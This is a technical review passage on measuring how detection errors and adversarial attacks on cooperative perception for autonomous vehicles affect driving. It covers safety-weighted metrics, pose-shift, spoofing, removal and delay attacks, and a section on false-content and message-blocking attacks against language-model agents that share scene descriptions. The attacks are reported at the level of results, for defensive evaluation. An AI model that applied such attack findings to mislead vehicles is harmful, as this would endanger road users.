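*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 LiDAR detectors: eight designs, each at two stages of training. With each detector, a simulated car drove 36 city routes of about 1.5 kilometres in CARLA. The researchers recorded collisions and CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

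All the correlations in this table are absolute values, and 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

| Metric | Collision rate, 12 models | Collisions, 16 models | Driving score, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AP | 0.699 | 0.903 | 0.805 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Mean USC | 0.814 | – | – |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | – | – |
| AP weighted by inverse distance | – | 0.955 | below 0.805 |
| Average displacement error | – | 0.770 | 0.784 |
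| Final displacement error | – | 0.653 | 0.703 |

In the smaller study, adding USC raised the correlation well above that of mean AP. But with only 12 models, the rough 95% ranges for the true correlation overlap, at 0.21 to 0.91 for mean AP and 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC. Ten of the models were also fine-tuned versions of the other two. If the fine-tuning used the safety-oriented training method that the same paper proposes, the models differed mainly in the property that USC measures, which would favour USC.

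In the larger study, plain AP already predicted collisions with a correlation of 0.903. Weighting by distance raised that correlation to 0.955 but lowered the correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that distance weighting rewards cautious vehicles, which complete less of the route.

The planner-centric metrics did worst on collisions, which is surprising because they measure the effect on planning directly. But all these results depend on one planner, and another might respond to different errors. Speed is another reason to use offline metrics, which took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days for a full driving test.

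Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the route, and averaged the results over ten training runs. With an exponent of 4, the share of planned trajectories that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Average EC-IoU rose from 42.5% to 43.3%, but ordinary IoU fell slightly and NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a developer who selected models by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions.

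### A test with cooperating sensors

Liao and colleagues also applied EC-IoU to cooperative detection, using recordings of an intersection from the TUMTraf dataset. The data came from a front camera and a LiDAR scanner on the ego vehicle, along with roadside cameras and another LiDAR scanner. The detector, CoopDet3D, merged the feature maps by taking the larger value at each position.

The original evaluation counted every object visible from a roadside camera and accepted any box with an IoU of at least 0.1. Liao and colleagues counted only objects visible from the ego's camera and raised the threshold to 0.7 for cars and similar vehicles, 0.5 for bicycles and 0.3 for pedestrians. They then computed mean AP twice, once with ordinary IoU and once with EC-IoU.

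| Sensors | Agents | Ego-view AP | The same with EC-IoU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Vehicle only | 28.56 | 30.98 | +2.42 |
| Camera | Cooperative | 54.11 | 43.33 | −10.78 |
| LiDAR | Vehicle only | 56.98 | 55.09 | −1.89 |
| LiDAR | Cooperative | 67.49 | 55.76 | −11.73 |
| Both | Vehicle only | 61.92 | 60.94 | −0.98 |
| Both | Cooperative | 71.11 | 68.44 | −2.67 |

Cooperation raised ego-view AP with every combination of sensors, but switching to EC-IoU lowered the cooperative scores more than the vehicle-only ones. For LiDAR, the benefit of cooperation shrank from 10.5 points to 0.7. Liao and colleagues suggest that merging the roadside view pulls boxes slightly away from the ego vehicle, and show a case where the cooperative detector placed the car ahead too far away.

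No agent was malicious in this test, so researchers who use EC-IoU to study attacks would need a baseline with only honest agents. Otherwise, they could mistake this ordinary bias for the effect of an attack.

The ego-view rule has a serious drawback for cooperative detection. It drops every object fully hidden from the ego, and these are the objects that sharing is meant to reveal. The pedestrian behind the truck would not count, so the score would not change if the roadside unit revealed the pedestrian or if a malicious collaborator hid the pedestrian again. The rule also excludes anything outside the front camera's view, such as a car approaching from the side.

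Hoss requires each test to state whether it counts hidden objects. Leaving them out can be fair if the planner already accounts for the possibility that someone is standing behind an obstacle. For cooperative detection, a more useful rule would include every object that at least one agent can see and that could conflict with the ego's path, and would report results separately for those the ego cannot see.

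### How the weights would behave under attack

The tests described above used ordinary detectors or simulated sensor errors. None included an attacker, so they don't measure how well the weighted scores track harm when somebody chooses the errors. The formulas still reveal some weaknesses.

**Removal** has little direct effect on NDS-USC. The USC part averages only matched boxes, so it leaves out any object that disappears from the output. Mean USC even rises if the missing object's box had scored below average. The miss lowers NDS-USC through mean AP, which makes up half of NDS and therefore a quarter of NDS-USC. If the other boxes keep their quality, an attack that lowers mean AP by four points lowers NDS-USC by only one.

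Spoofing does not lower risk-ranked recall, because recall ignores false positives. Bansal and colleagues accept this, arguing that a vehicle that detects obstacles everywhere may be unable to drive but is still safe. But sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, as Deng and colleagues point out. The object score in *EPSM* also adds up only real objects, so a ghost car has no weight of its own.

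Pose shift can exploit USC's tolerance for boxes that are too near. If a malicious collaborator makes the car ahead appear several metres closer than it is, USC can remain at 1 while the ego vehicle brakes hard for no reason. Support distance error and the planner-centric metrics would record this error.

Weighting also doesn't stop a long test from diluting a short attack, so a study should still report the attacked frames separately.

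An attack study could avoid most of these problems by weighting misses and ghosts separately and reporting both counts. Wang and colleagues did a simple version of this when they split their removal attack results by distance and visibility, which needs no severity model.

### Who chooses the weights?

Every weighted metric depends on debatable assumptions. The model behind risk-ranked recall assumes that every object can accelerate at 7.5 m/s². An ego vehicle travelling at 50 km/h takes 2.05 seconds to stop. At that acceleration, a pedestrian starting from rest would reach about 15 m/s in the same time, which is faster than any sprinter. The assumption is cautious, but it puts many harmless pedestrians in the same rank as real dangers.

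EPSM's weights of 16 and 4 are also choices, as are the four collision factors that Volk and colleagues spaced by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into levels. EPSM's severity model depends on a pedestrian's age. At an impact speed of 30 km/h, its formula gives a 34% risk of death or serious injury for a 40-year-old and 62% for an 80-year-old. These may be accurate accident statistics, but using them makes missing the younger person a smaller error. Detection datasets usually don't record age, so a study would have to assume one.

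An attacker can exploit these choices by looking for dangerous errors that carry little weight. For example, if the weight depends on the ego vehicle's current path, it may be too low for a car that becomes dangerous once the ego vehicle changes lanes.

Hoss thinks the rules for counting hits and misses probably can't contain a complete specification of safe driving, because public roads are too varied. This is a good argument against relying on a single safety score, but not for using plain AP, which gives equal weight to errors that few people would consider equally dangerous. Planner-centric metrics replace explicit weights with the planner's priorities, which are harder to inspect.

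Researchers can test whether the exact weights matter by varying the disputed settings. The weights hardly matter if one defence beats another at every plausible exponent, severity scale and time limit. If the ranking changes, researchers should report which assumption decides it.

Converting a weighted score into a number of crashes requires further assumptions. Liao and colleagues estimate that cooperative perception could cut collisions at an intersection used by both human drivers and automated vehicles from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They multiply a gain of 7.5 points in EC-IoU-based AP by a slope derived from an assumed correlation of 0.8, which they chose with the results for the USC scores in mind. The slope also uses the chance variation in yearly collisions at one intersection, not the variation that better or worse detectors would cause. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong.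 The 7.5-point gain comes from models that use both cameras and LiDAR. For the LiDAR-only gain of 0.67 points, the same formula gives a reduction of about 0.25 collisions a year instead of 2.8.

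## How is the effect of an attack on driving measured?

Several programs stand between a false detection and a crash, and each can absorb the error or enlarge it. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object, and a predictor extends that path a few seconds into the future. The planner then chooses a route and speed for the ego, and the controller turns the plan into steering and braking. Researchers can measure the error after each step:

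| Stage | What can go wrong | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The object's estimated position or speed drifts | Position error in metres |
| Prediction | The object seems to be heading somewhere else | Predicted-path error, minimum predicted distance to the ego |
| Planning | The ego brakes for nothing, or too late | Unneeded braking, time to collision |
| Control and outcome | The ego hits something or gets stuck | Collisions, impact speed, driving score |

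*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counts a system-level attack as successful only if the false output passes down this chain and causes a system failure. Many attacks do not cause one. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that studies of attacks on single vehicles had mostly counted the frames in which the detector missed an object, without testing the rest of the vehicle's software. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that some attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on driving once tracking, planning and control were included. A tracker that keeps an object for a few frames after the detector loses it can compensate for many missed detections.

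Two measures describe how close the ego comes to a crash. For a stationary object in its path they are:

time to collision = distance ÷ speed

deceleration needed = speed ÷ (2 × time to collision)

With 1.5 seconds to a collision, an ego vehicle travelling at 22 km/h needs to brake gently, at only 2.0 m/s². At 50 km/h it needs 4.6 m/s², and at 100 km/h it needs 9.3 m/s², which is about the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. The same time to collision can therefore be harmless at low speed but too short to stop in at high speed. *CooperDrive* (2026) reports both time to collision and the deceleration needed for cooperation without an attack. Compared with using only the ego's own sensors, cooperation more than tripled the minimum time to collision and cut the deceleration needed to a fifth.

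### How half a metre becomes several

Small errors can also become larger as the software processes them. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a pose-shift attack that moves a real car in the ego's output by at most half a metre in each frame. The move-in version makes a car in the next lane seem to drift into the ego's lane, so the ego brakes unnecessarily. The move-out version makes a car that partly blocks the ego's lane seem to be outside it, so the ego brakes late or not at all.

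On recorded data, the attacker falsified only three consecutive frames, or 0.3 seconds. If the shift grows to half a metre in that time and the tracker treats it as real motion, the car seems to be moving sideways at 1.7 metres per second. A prediction two seconds ahead then places the car 3.3 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane. In the experiments, the shifts produced about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which the predictor increased to an average of about 3 to 5 metres along the predicted path.

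Zhang and colleagues ran the move-in attack on 102 scenarios from OPV2V and 45 from V2X-Real. They called a scenario dangerous if the predicted path brought the other car within 3 metres of the ego, close enough that they expect driving software to brake hard. The table gives the share of dangerous scenarios for each of three attackers: one who knows the ego's predictor fully, one who can only query it, and one who prepared the attack on a different predictor.

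| Fusion method and data | Full knowledge | Queries only | Different predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 24.5% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 46.1% | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 38.2% | 23.5% | 45.9% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 11.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The range is 19 to 50% on simulated recordings and 7 to 11% on real ones. The gap probably comes more from traffic than from the realism of the sensors. Without an attack, the closest predicted distance averaged about 7 metres on V2X-Real and 4.6 metres on OPV2V. The attack reduced this distance by similar amounts on both, 0.2 to 0.9 metres on average, but the distances on V2X-Real started further above the 3-metre threshold.

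These percentages describe scenarios chosen because another car was already near the ego. The 102 OPV2V cases come from only 13 longer recordings, so they are less varied than 102 separate recordings would be. The published table doesn't give the share of scenarios in which the distance was under 3 metres without an attack. That share was probably small, since distances without an attack clustered tightly around 4.6 metres.

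Predicted-path error is a poor substitute for predicted distance. The error here is the average displacement between the other car's predicted and true paths, whereas planner-centric detection metrics apply the same formula to the ego's own plan. On AttFusion, the attacker with full knowledge caused an average error of 9.7 metres and made 24.5% of scenarios dangerous. With a different predictor, the error was only 5.1 metres, but half of the scenarios were dangerous. One failed attack shifted the predicted path 6.6 metres away from the ego, and the other car never came closer than 8.1 metres. At an intersection, an error of only 1.7 metres reduced the predicted distance to 0.9 metres.

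The 9.7-metre average is much higher than the median error this attacker achieved, which Zhang and colleagues put at about 3 metres. They put the median error it was aiming for at about 9 metres. A few very large errors may have pulled up the average, or the table may partly reflect the intended path.

### Why a frame-by-frame score misses it

A sideways shift of half a metre does not affect AP@0.5 and would affect AP@0.7 in only three frames. The danger comes about a second later, when the boxes can all be correct again but the tracker's record of the car's movement is still wrong. A frame-by-frame score would therefore show no error in the frame in which the ego vehicle brakes.

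Average precision also does not depend on the order of frames, so two sequences of detections with the same AP can produce different tracks. If the ego's detections of a car are half a metre too far left in one frame and half a metre too far right in the next, the errors largely cancel out in the tracker. If the errors are all towards the ego's lane, they look like a lane change.

### When the ego can react

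Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack as a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator to see how the ego would respond. The ego, whose only collaborator was the attacker, drove with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead.

The move-in attack was tested on 12 roads where the ego otherwise cruised without braking. The ego braked on 9 of them (75%), losing 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. This deceleration of 3.3 m/s² is firm braking but not an emergency stop. In the worst case, the ego slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h on a clear road.

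In the move-out attack, a stopped car stood partly in the ego's lane. The ego braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 cases, with the time to collision falling from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5. This category covers very different situations. At 22 km/h, a case with just under 1.5 seconds left could still end safely with gentle braking. In the worst case, the ego was still doing 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left and would have needed to brake at about 31 m/s² to stop in time, which no car can do. Two of the published cases ended in collisions, at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h. It would therefore be useful to report impact speed and the deceleration needed alongside a count of late braking.

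So few runs prove that small pose shifts can pass through a whole chain of driving software and change what the vehicle does. They say much less about how often this happens:

| Outcome | Runs | Measured rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded braking | 9 of 12 | 75% | 43–95% |
| Dangerously late braking | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |

The ranges overlap so much that the difference between the two attacks could easily be due to chance. The ranges also assume a random sample of roads, but the attacker searched for roads where the attack had an effect. On some of those roads, the car didn't brake when the researchers ran the attack again. Having no honest collaborators also helps the attacker, though perhaps only a little, since nearby honest cars weakened the shifts only slightly in the detection tests.

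Comparing defences would take many more runs. To show reliably that a defence halves the share of runs with unneeded braking, from 75% to 37.5%, a study would need roughly 24 runs with the defence and 24 without. To show that it halves the collision rate, from 5% to 2.5%, the study would need about 900 of each.

The failed attacks show which part of the software stopped the error. In one, the false lane change was too far ahead for the cruise control to treat the other car as a vehicle to follow. In another, the attacker falsified only every second frame, and the stopped car reappeared in the lane in the other frames. PoseGuard raised an alarm in all 22 runs, but the test doesn't show that these alarms would prevent braking or collisions.

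### Recordings, simulators and test tracks

| Test | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | Cheap, repeatable, can use real sensor data | The ego cannot react |
| Closed-loop simulation | The ego reacts, and crashes hurt nobody | Sensors, traffic and road grip are simulated |
| Physical test | Real sensors, radio and vehicle | Expensive, risky and hard to repeat exactly |

*Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024), which introduced the simulation platform V2Xverse, argues for closed-loop simulation as a compromise between recordings and road tests. Recordings may not show how driving systems differ, and road tests are expensive and dangerous.

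A study can also combine real and emulated parts, which makes its results easy to misread. In their earlier study of spoofing and removal, Zhang and colleagues recorded three cars with LiDAR, satellite positioning and radio at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle tests at the University of Michigan. The cars drove four spoofing scenarios and four removal scenarios, with other cars as objects to detect. The driving, sensor data and network traces were real, and each recording lasted five seconds. The researchers inserted the false data into the recordings afterwards and examined how Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, responded.

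In one scenario, the ego vehicle was turning right on a green light when the attack created a fake vehicle crossing its path. Under early fusion, the fake vehicle appeared in 76% of frames, and Apollo stopped for it. In another, the ego vehicle was pulling out of a parking place while a car approached from behind. The attack hid that car for the first 45 of 50 frames and failed in the last five, too late to prevent a collision. Apollo reported the collision, but no real car braked or crashed in either scenario.

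All eight scenarios produced the intended stop or collision under both early and intermediate fusion. This is good evidence that the attacks work on real LiDAR data and that widely used driving software can act on the result. It is weaker evidence of what would happen next, because a recording cannot show the consequences of a decision that differs from the one made when it was recorded.

The Mcity recordings also provided a driving measure for defences, the warning time. CAD raised its alarms an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or stop. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle travels 21 metres in that time, which is enough distance to stop with firm braking if it reacts immediately.

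Fully physical tests of cooperative perception are still difficult, even without an attacker. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) combines three real vehicles on a test track with a matching CARLA simulation that can add virtual vehicles to the scene. The team could not synchronise the real vehicles with the simulation frame by frame, so it had to repeat runs. It computed the perception scores in the simulation, and the paper describes the track demonstration as a proof of concept.

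### Delay as a form of harm

Offline average precision doesn't account for how long the ego takes to produce its boxes, but a real vehicle keeps moving while it computes them. Wang and colleagues therefore measured processing time under their CP-FREEZER attack, which floods the ego with candidate boxes. The table gives the times for three of their four detectors on the oldest and newest graphics processors they tested.

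| Detector | Processor | Normal time per frame | Under attack | Average increase | Frames over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAlign | RTX 2080 Super | 0.050 s | 4.08 s | 91× | 100% |
| AttFusion | RTX 2080 Super | 0.039 s | 2.98 s | 89× | 99.6% |
| V2VAM | RTX 2080 Super | 0.042 s | 1.01 s | 23× | 15.3% |
| CoAlign | RTX 4090 | 0.021 s | 1.73 s | 87× | 99.8% |
| AttFusion | RTX 4090 | 0.018 s | 1.29 s | 81× | 1.1% |
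| V2VAM | RTX 4090 | 0.023 s | 0.48 s | 24× | 0% |

The delay in seconds is more informative than either the slowdown multiple or the attack's success rate. The best-known result, a more than 90-fold increase in processing time to over 3 seconds per frame, applies to CoAlign on the oldest processor. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 57 metres in 4.08 seconds. On the newest processor, AttFusion became 81 times slower, but the attack's success rate was only 1.1% because most frames stayed under the 1.5-second limit. The vehicle would still travel 18 metres before it had a detection result.

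Wang and colleagues took their 1.5-second limit on delay from research on time to collision, which is a different quantity. A delay of 1.5 seconds does no harm on an empty road, but half a second can be too long if a pedestrian steps out nearby. The harm also depends on what the ego does while it waits. If the ego kept its own detector running separately, it could fall back on that after a deadline and lose only the benefit of sharing.

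The older processor belongs to a research vehicle, but Wang and colleagues tested it on OPV2V recordings without driving the vehicle. The closest evidence on crashes comes from *SlowTrack* (2023), which studied a single vehicle with cameras. Its attack slowed the whole perception system and caused crashes in 95% of simulated runs on average, compared with about 30% for earlier delay attacks and none without an attack. This makes it plausible that CP-FREEZER's delays would cause crashes too, but the same rates can't be assumed for a different system.

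Defences can make the delay worse. Against CP-FREEZER, ROBOSAC raised AttFusion's mean AP at an overlap of 0.5 from 0 to 0.71, but its repeated detector runs increased the slowdown from 81-fold to 778-fold. A frame that normally takes 0.018 seconds would then take about 14 seconds. ROBOSAC would still look like a successful defence if it were scored offline. Retraining the detectors on attacked data didn't solve the problem either. Most lost all their accuracy, and V2VAM, which kept a mean AP of 0.89, still became almost 19 times slower.

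A defence also takes time when there is no attack. PoseGuard adds less than 5 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels at most 7 centimetres. CAD takes 92 milliseconds, in which the same vehicle travels 1.3 metres. These delays add to the time the driving system already needs. In the cooperative driving system of *Defer to Plan* (2026), one cycle takes 177 milliseconds, about 90% of it for perception. If CAD had to finish before planning could start, the cycle would take about 50% longer.

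### Driving scores and collision counts

Many closed-loop studies report CARLA's driving score, which is a product:

driving score = share of route completed × penalty factors

Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, each collision with a vehicle by 0.60, and each collision with a fixed object by 0.65. An ego that completes 80% of its route and hits one car therefore scores 0.48, the same as an ego that gets stuck after 48% without hitting anything.

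*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used this score to test attacks and a defence in 32 simulated scenarios with four cooperating vehicles. The agents share written descriptions of the scene, which language models produce and read, instead of feature maps or boxes. The results therefore illustrate the measures well but don't predict how an attack on shared detection features would affect driving. The collision columns show collisions per kilometre.

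| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Fixed-object collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sharing | 55.9 | 72.1% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| No sharing | 34.7 | 55.7% | 0.65 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Messages blocked | 39.6 | 58.0% | 0.88 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| False content | 30.3 | 42.6% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| False content, with defence | 51.3 | 62.5% | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

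False content produced the lowest driving score of any condition, including no sharing. Vehicles under this attack had fewer collisions of every kind per kilometre than vehicles without sharing, but scored badly largely because they completed less of their routes. Blocking messages produced a higher driving score than false content but caused the most collisions with pedestrians and vehicles. A regulator worried about injuries would therefore rank blocking as the worse attack, while an operator worried about stranded vehicles would rank false content as worse.

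The defence raised the driving score by 21 points when the shared content was false, which Gao and colleagues express as a 69% improvement over the score under attack without the defence. The defended system retained 78% of the benefit that cooperation gives over driving without sharing.

These scores don't reflect the time the defence takes. Each check took about one second, but this had no effect on the drive because the simulator paused until every model had produced its output. With other language models, the check took between 0.7 and 3.1 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 10 to 43 metres. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that none of the models was fast enough for real-time use.

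Raw collision counts can mislead as well. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulated traffic in which vehicles act on messages from other vehicles, and recorded 66 collisions without an attack. With false messages about speed and motion, the total rose to 105, but the researchers could link only 17 collisions to attacked messages. The others may have come from wider changes in traffic or from chance. When several attacks were combined, the total was still 66, although seven of those collisions were linked to the attack. When the network was flooded, the total was 65. A total that stays the same or falls does not prove safety, so a study needs to trace each collision to the data the vehicle acted on.

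### Whose planner, and which scenarios?

The evidence supports the objection that each of these results describes only one planner in a handful of chosen scenes. On AttFusion, the share of dangerous scenarios rose from 24.5% to 50.0% when the ego used a different predictor, although the attacker had not prepared for that predictor. The cruise control's rule for choosing which vehicle to follow determined whether a false lane change caused braking. In Gao and colleagues' system, adding 4,096 meaningless characters to the input of a vehicle that shared nothing raised its driving score from 34.7 to 40.0. They attribute this to the extra computation the characters give the language model, though with 32 scenarios some of the rise may be chance. Either way, a five-point change in driving score may have nothing to do with the content of the messages.

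Driving results depend on the planner as well as the attack, so detection results from the same runs should be reported too. If an attack hides a pedestrian and the ego vehicle avoids a crash only because its planner is cautious near parked trucks, the detection results still show the miss, which could cause a crash with a less cautious planner. If detection scores barely change but the ego brakes hard, the tracks and predictions show where the error grew. Running each scene without the attack, with only the ego's own sensors, and with a second planner would separate the attack's effect from the planner's.

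Detection scores also depend on the chosen scenes, so reporting them doesn't remove the objection. If researchers publish the boxes detected under attack for each frame, another team can feed them to its own planner and see how it first responds. Once that planner brakes or steers differently from the recorded drive, the boxes no longer match the ego vehicle's position, and the team needs to run its own closed-loop test.
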